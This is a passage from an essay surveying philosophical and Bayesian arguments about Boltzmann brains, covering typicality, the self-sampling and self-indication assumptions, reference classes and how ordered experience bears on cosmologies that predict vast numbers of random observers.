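Now suppose that Labelscramble produces a random string of 100 characters, while a mislabelled bottle always carries the name and description of a real drug. There are more than 10^141 such strings using the 26 letters alone, and nearly all are gibberish. A readable label is then almost decisive evidence that you did not take Labelscramble, even though the label names that drug, and the bottle is probably mislabelled.

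Boltzmann brains resemble this last case, because random brains could have a far wider range of experiences than humans do. Your orderly experience, including everything you have read about cosmology, is therefore much more likely if you are a human in a small universe without Boltzmann brains than if you are a Boltzmann brain in a large one. If you should also treat yourself as a random member of the observers who share your evidence, you should conclude, on Elga's model, that the universe is small. Otherwise, you can be confident that you are a human in a large universe. Neither conclusion undermines itself. The small universe would stop being credible only if the evidence for a large one became extraordinarily strong, and then other strange explanations, such as a conspiracy or a bout of insanity, would compete with the idea that you are a Boltzmann brain.

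Elga does not claim to settle which answer is right, and he acknowledges that his model relies on a disputed rule for reasoning about one's own place in the world. But if Elga is correct, Carroll can't reject a cosmology merely because it seems to undermine itself, and must instead compare how well each hypothesis accounts for the evidence.

### Evidence that there are brains, and evidence that you are one

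In *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024) had already used the wide range of Boltzmann brains' experiences to defend one of Elga's answers. They argue that you can accept a universe full of Boltzmann brains, including many with experiences exactly like yours, and remain confident that you are not one.

They start from the assumption that, before you learned any cosmology, you were justified in trusting your senses. In Bayesian terms, the new odds that you are a brain are the old odds multiplied by the ratio

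P(your evidence if you are a brain) / P(your evidence if you are an ordinary observer).

If the old odds that you are a Boltzmann brain were 1 to 100, this ratio would have to be at least 100 for you to be as likely a brain as not. It is below one, because a random brain is less likely than an ordinary observer to have your particular coherent experience. So the evidence slightly strengthens your belief that you are ordinary, even if it also convinces you that the universe is full of brains.

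This can be true even though the evidence supports a universe full of brains, and such a universe makes it more likely that you are one. If A supports B and B supports C, A need not support C. For example, if a roulette ball landed on 1 or 2, it is more likely to have landed on 2 or 3, and if it landed on 2 or 3, it is more likely to have landed on 3 or 4. But a ball that landed on 1 or 2 cannot have landed on 3 or 4. Pointing to the specific hypothesis that you are a brain having exactly this experience does not help the sceptic either. Seeing a cup of coffee makes it more likely that you are hallucinating a cup of coffee, but not that you are hallucinating at all.

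The disagreement is over where the starting odds come from. Dogramaci and Schoenfield take them from an existing trust in the senses, whereas Schwitzgebel, in his objection to the ten-second test, takes them from the numbers of brains and ordinary observers. Anyone who accepts Dogramaci and Schoenfield's approach can answer that objection, but must reject Center Indifference, the principle that if several observers in the same universe all fit your evidence, you should think yourself equally likely to be any of them. Gott's Copernican principle is much the same, so he could use their answer only by giving up the premise that made Boltzmann brains a problem for him.

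Dogramaci and Schoenfield also argue that Center Indifference has an absurd consequence. Let H be the hypothesis that at least 99% of the brains with your evidence are Boltzmann brains. By Center Indifference, H makes it more likely that you are one. H must therefore be less likely if you are an ordinary observer than if you are a Boltzmann brain. But if you are a Boltzmann brain, they say, your evidence is random and tells you nothing about the universe, so H should remain less than 50% likely. So even assuming you are a reliable ordinary observer, no evidence could make H more likely than not. That would be strange, since a reliable observer might see the brains.

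Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, rejects the step about random evidence. H concerns only the brains that share your evidence, and you can learn a good deal about those from a random brain's evidence. Suppose you remember tossing 100 fair coins and seeing them all land tails. A reliable observer has that experience about once in 10^30 attempts, while a randomly formed memory might as easily contain 100 tails as any other number. Even if Boltzmann brains made up only 10% of the brains with orderly memories of such a trial, they would outnumber ordinary observers with this particular memory by about 10^27 to one. So H can be very likely if you are a Boltzmann brain with that evidence, and the absurd consequence does not follow. This defends Center Indifference against one objection but doesn't show that the principle is true. Pittard supports the principle by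 arguing that two such observers inhabit the same universe, so no simpler or better theory could favour being one over the other.

Pittard agrees that you should not conclude that you are a Boltzmann brain, but thinks the usual replies miss a more serious worry. Suppose the dominance of Boltzmann brains in the universe came to seem as certain as the existence of many galaxies. Given Center Indifference, you could not accept this and still trust your memory. You could decide that the scientists were wrong, but that becomes less plausible as their evidence improves. Or you could decide that they never said this, and that you were dreaming, deceived or living in a simulation. Someone who seemed to see 100 coins land tails might reasonably suspect a dream before accepting it as chance, and Pittard thinks strong enough evidence for Boltzmann brains could have a similar effect. He concedes that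 the present evidence is too weak for this, because cosmology is unsettled and it would not be very surprising if the leading models were wrong about the brains.

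## Does ordered experience count against a universe full of Boltzmann brains?

Most randomly formed brains would experience a jumble, so your ordered experience seems to count against a cosmology that predicts vast numbers of them.

Gott often gets the credit for the argument from order. He supplies its main premise, that your observations should be typical, but does not draw its conclusion. The argument also assumes less than he does, because a Boltzmann brain could have an ordered experience too, and it rejects the kind of model he was defending.

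### Page's calculation

Page (2017) gives the clearest version of this argument in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, a reply to Carroll, who had rejected cosmologies full of Boltzmann brains as cognitively unstable. Page thought it was enough to use ordinary Bayesian reasoning and ask how probable each theory makes the observation we actually have.

To illustrate his formulas, suppose there are 1,000 possible observations, 10 ordered and 990 disordered. The brain-free theory has only ordinary observers, who make each ordered observation once. The crowded theory adds a million Boltzmann brains, which make one observation each. Together, the brains make every possible observation 1,000 times.

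You now make one particular ordered observation. Its probability is 1/10 under the brain-free theory and about 1/999 under the crowded theory, where it accounts for 1,001 of the 1,000,010 observations. Your observation therefore favours the brain-free theory by about 100 to 1.

In general, the ratio is

1 + pD / (n + p)O,

where O and D are the numbers of possible ordered and disordered observations, n is how often ordinary observers make each ordered one, and p is how often Boltzmann brains make each observation of either kind. As p grows, the ratio levels off at 1 + D/O, which is 100 here. A mere thousand brains, one for each possible observation, would already give about 50 to 1, and infinitely many would give no more than 100 to 1. The strength of the evidence depends mostly on how far disordered experiences outnumber ordered ones, and very little on how far brains outnumber people.

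The crowded theory can still be the more probable one if it was more than 100 times as plausible to begin with. Page accepts this, and notes that cosmologists worry about Boltzmann brains because simple theories seem to predict them. But he expects the real ratio of disordered to ordered observations to be so large that a somewhat more complicated theory without the brains would still be more probable.

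The calculation also gives anyone already sure of the crowded theory no reason to think they aren't a Boltzmann brain. Under that theory, Boltzmann brains make 1,000 of the 1,001 observations that match yours, so the probability that you are one is 1,000/1,001. If the two theories start out equally likely, your chance of being one ends up at about 1%, but only because the crowded theory has become improbable.

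### The same numbers under other rules

Page's calculation treats your observation as a random draw from all the observations a theory predicts. This is a form of the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from the actual observers in your reference class. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours theories in proportion to how many observers they predict.

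SIA reverses the result. If we weight each theory by its number of observations, the crowded theory starts ahead by 1,000,010 to 10, or 100,001 to 1. The hundredfold penalty for disorder reduces this to 1,001 to 1, the ratio of how often your observation occurs in the two theories. You should then be nearly certain that the universe is crowded and that you are a Boltzmann brain. Carroll describes SIA as merely cancelling the penalty, but he is discussing a version of the argument in which only ordinary observers have our data. If the brains can share your observation, SIA more than cancels the penalty and favours the crowded theory.

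Bostrom's objection to SIA is called the Presumptuous Philosopher. In Neal's (2006) version, from *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, one theory predicts ten trillion intelligent species and an equally plausible rival predicts ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA favors the first theory by a trillion to one. Hardly any experiment could change her mind, because the chance that the experimenters were careless or dishonest is far greater than one in a trillion. But SIA also cancels the Doomsday Argument, the inference from our early place in human history that humanity will probably not last very long. Gott's forecast for the human species is closely related to that argument, so he would have his own reasons to avoid SIA.

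Neal, a statistician, rejects both assumptions as ad hoc. Under his alternative, full non-indexical conditioning, you use everything you remember, but only as evidence that someone in the universe has those memories. You then compare theories by how probable they make it that such a person exists. In a universe of moderate size, this gives the same answers as SSA and SIA together, because doubling the number of observers doubles the small chance that one of them has your memories. In the example above, however, both theories guarantee that somebody makes your observation, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 and the order in your experience doesn't favor either theory.

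Neal saw this limitation. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons stores just one binary digit, there are about 10^(30 billion) possible sets of memories, so an exact duplicate of you is unlikely unless the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see. In a universe below that size, his rule works well for misleading experiments, because someone with all your memories, including your memory of a result, is much more likely to exist if the result is correct. But a universe old enough to be full of Boltzmann brains also contains duplicates of you. Neal concedes that his rule can't distinguish between theories in that case, and for the time being he recommends ignoring infinite universes, which doesn't help much with a puzzle about an infinite future. And if the universe without Boltzmann brains were small enough that nobody was likely to have your memories, his rule would favour the universe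 full of them, possibly by an enormous factor.

Carroll's summary of the rule adds the step that you should regard yourself as randomly chosen from all the observers who share your data. Neal's own statement does not include this step. His rule leaves the two theories equally probable and does not specify which of the 1,001 matching observers you are. With Carroll's addition, you have roughly an even chance of being a Boltzmann brain. Carroll's conclusion that the approach leaves the Boltzmann brain problem intact depends on this added step.

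### Are we typical?

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, rejected the idea of a random draw altogether. In their example, one theory predicts that Jupiter's atmosphere contains far more intelligent beings than the Earth does, and another predicts that it contains none. If we must be typical of intelligent beings in the solar system, our being human is evidence against the first theory. In Carroll's version, this reasoning reduces an even chance that a trillion Jovians exist to below 1% before anyone has looked for them.

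Hartle and Srednicki call the mistake the "selection fallacy". Picking one intelligent being at random from the solar system and finding a human would be evidence against a large population of Jovians, but nobody has made such a pick. They add that if noticing your own humanity counted as a random pick, the two of them, both human, would have to count the evidence twice. In their view, we know only that our data exist somewhere at least once, so brains with different data, including all the disordered ones, are irrelevant.

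Page (2007) had already replied to this in *Typicality Defended*, ten years before his Bayesian calculation. He agrees that no draw took place, but he thinks we should calculate as if one had. Physicists who accept the many-worlds version of quantum mechanics do something similar when they assign probabilities to branches that all exist. Page imagines a universe certain to contain one region whose observer sees one thing and 999 regions whose observers see another. Both observations certainly exist, so their probabilities of existing add up to two. But you can make only one of them at a time, so the probabilities of what you will see must add up to one, and he would make them 0.001 and 0.999.

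Page argues that without this requirement, a theory with a large enough universe would perfectly explain any observation, because somebody in that universe would make it. Astronomers could then learn very little from what they observe, and the best theory might be that everything possible exists.

This is a serious objection. Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, accept that the mere existence of our data can't distinguish between theories of very large universes. They therefore add a "xerographic distribution", a set of probabilities for which of the many copies of your data is you. Physics does not supply these probabilities, so scientists have to assume them and test them together with the theory. Typicality is one of many possible assumptions, in which every copy has the same probability.

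If we assume that we are typical in a universe full of Boltzmann brains, we are probably Boltzmann brains, and what we see next will have nothing to do with what we remember, so we can't predict anything. If we instead give all the probability to copies of us near a big bang, we get the usual predictions, and Srednicki and Hartle argue that each successful prediction supports the assumption that we are atypical. They say we do not know whether we are Boltzmann brains. They cite Gott's paper for a related idea, presumably his ten-second test. Gott had singled them out as the only authors on the problem who questioned typicality.

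Their proposal changes the result of Page's calculation. If we assign all the probability to ordinary observers, the crowded theory predicts your observation with a probability of 1/10, the same as the brain-free theory. The 100 to 1 ratio then counts against the assumption that you are typical rather than against the crowded theory.

Carroll says this "seems like cheating", because it again favours observers for having accurate memories. It also rules out in advance the inhabitants of a galaxy that formed as a fluctuation, who might work out the laws of physics correctly, and observers who might be fooled for a while, then discover their mistake when the microwave background vanished from their telescopes. Carroll sees no reason to be confident from the start that we are neither of these, and thinks such confidence is as presumptuous as ruling out the Jovians.

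Srednicki and Hartle could answer that nobody has observed that we are typical either. Their distribution matters even if we aren't sure it is right. Suppose you think it equally likely that the right distribution covers everyone and that it covers only ordinary observers. The crowded theory then gives your observation an average probability of about 1/20, and the odds favor the brain-free theory by only 2 to 1. For the odds to approach 100 to 1, you have to be almost certain that you are typical of all observers, including the brains.

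The record of such assumptions is mixed. Gott points to Edwin Hubble's discovery that other galaxies are receding from us equally in all directions. Astronomers assumed that every galaxy has a similar view, rather than that ours is at the centre of an explosion, and this assumption led to the big bang models and the successful prediction of the microwave background. Hartle and Srednicki point to Christiaan Huygens, who argued in 1698 that because the Earth is a planet like the others, the others probably have inhabitants and something that serves the same purpose as water.

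Even Srednicki and Hartle rely on typicality in the laboratory. In a large enough universe, a few physicists who measure a constant of nature will get a badly wrong answer by chance, and we trust our own measurements because we assume we are not among them. Srednicki and Hartle say this case differs from that of Boltzmann brains because all these laboratories are in the same physical situation, so there is no obvious way to single ours out, while Boltzmann brains and ordinary observers are in very different situations.

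### Which observers should we count?

People who agree that we are typical can still disagree about which group we are typical of. In a 2001 talk, Page suggested treating your current perception as a random choice from all conscious perceptions. Gott replied that he would then have to wonder why he was not an ant, since Earth has about 10^15 ants and he thought they might together have as many perceptions as we do. He preferred to count only intelligent observations, those of observers who can ask whether they are Boltzmann brains, because anyone taking part in the discussion must be such an observer. In 2007, Page still favoured counting every conscious perception.

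Gott's choice weakens the argument that readers attribute to him, because a brain that experiences only static probably can't ask his question. If none of the 990 disordered observations counts as intelligent, each ordered observation again has a probability of 1/10 in both theories, and the evidence against the crowded theory disappears. In practice, some of that evidence would remain, since a brain might reason well while seeing nonsense. Gott's original problem is unaffected, because brains with ordered experiences still outnumber ordinary observers by 1,000 to 1.

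According to *Boltzmann Brains and Anthropic Reference Classes (Updated)*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Bostrom requires the reference class to include at least every observer whose experience you could not tell apart from your own. For all you know, you might be any of them, so the class must also include Boltzmann brains with such experience.

The post challenges this with externalism, the philosophical view that the content of a thought depends partly on what caused it. You have beliefs about Barack Obama because events involving him affected your brain. If he had lost the 2008 election, your brain would now be in a different state. A Boltzmann brain in the same state as yours has no such connection to him, so its thoughts are not about him, just as a sheet of paper that formed by chance with his name on it would not refer to him. You therefore have evidence that the Boltzmann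 brain does not have, even if being that brain feels exactly like being you.

Several commenters replied that you can't reason from a difference you can't detect. One added that a Boltzmann brain following the post's advice would exclude itself from its reference class and be completely wrong. The post's author answered that the brain could not follow the advice, because it can't have thoughts about Boltzmann. The author was also not trying to refute a sceptic, and the usual argument against these cosmologies already assumes that you are not a Boltzmann brain, so a critic of the argument may assume it too.

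That defence does not work against Page, who assumes only that your experience is ordered. To protect the cosmology, the externalist also has to exclude every Boltzmann brain. If we exclude only those that match an ordinary observer, the crowded theory contains 10 ordered observations and 990,000 disordered ones, and the odds against it rise from 100 to 1 to about 99,000 to 1. The post's author leans towards excluding them all, because he doubts that the states of such a brain represent anything. But Page counts perceptions, and a brain that can't think about Obama might still perceive visual static.

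### Giving distant brains less weight

We could also keep every Boltzmann brain in the count but give some less weight. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal inductive prior, which gives weight to every computer program that would output your observations. A program's weight halves for each extra binary digit in its length. One such program simulates a universe from its laws and then gives your address in it.

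An ordinary observer's address takes fewer than 1,000 binary digits, which is enough to specify any place and time in the history of the observable universe, even at the smallest scale physicists use. Boltzmann brains are so sparse that locating one with your experience would typically take something like 10^66 digits, using Carroll's estimate of how often they form. Additional brains add little weight because they are farther away on average and need even longer addresses, so even infinitely many would have a negligible total weight.

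With this prior, the number of Boltzmann brains a theory predicts does not count against it. If a theory that predicts many Boltzmann brains and one that predicts none have equally simple laws, your ordered experience favours neither, and under both you are almost certainly an ordinary observer.

This is another unequal xerographic distribution, but it avoids part of Carroll's complaint because it doesn't depend on whether anyone's memories are accurate. It still needs a reason to think you are less likely to be an observer whose location is hard to describe, and Gott could not accept such a reason without giving up his Copernican principle.
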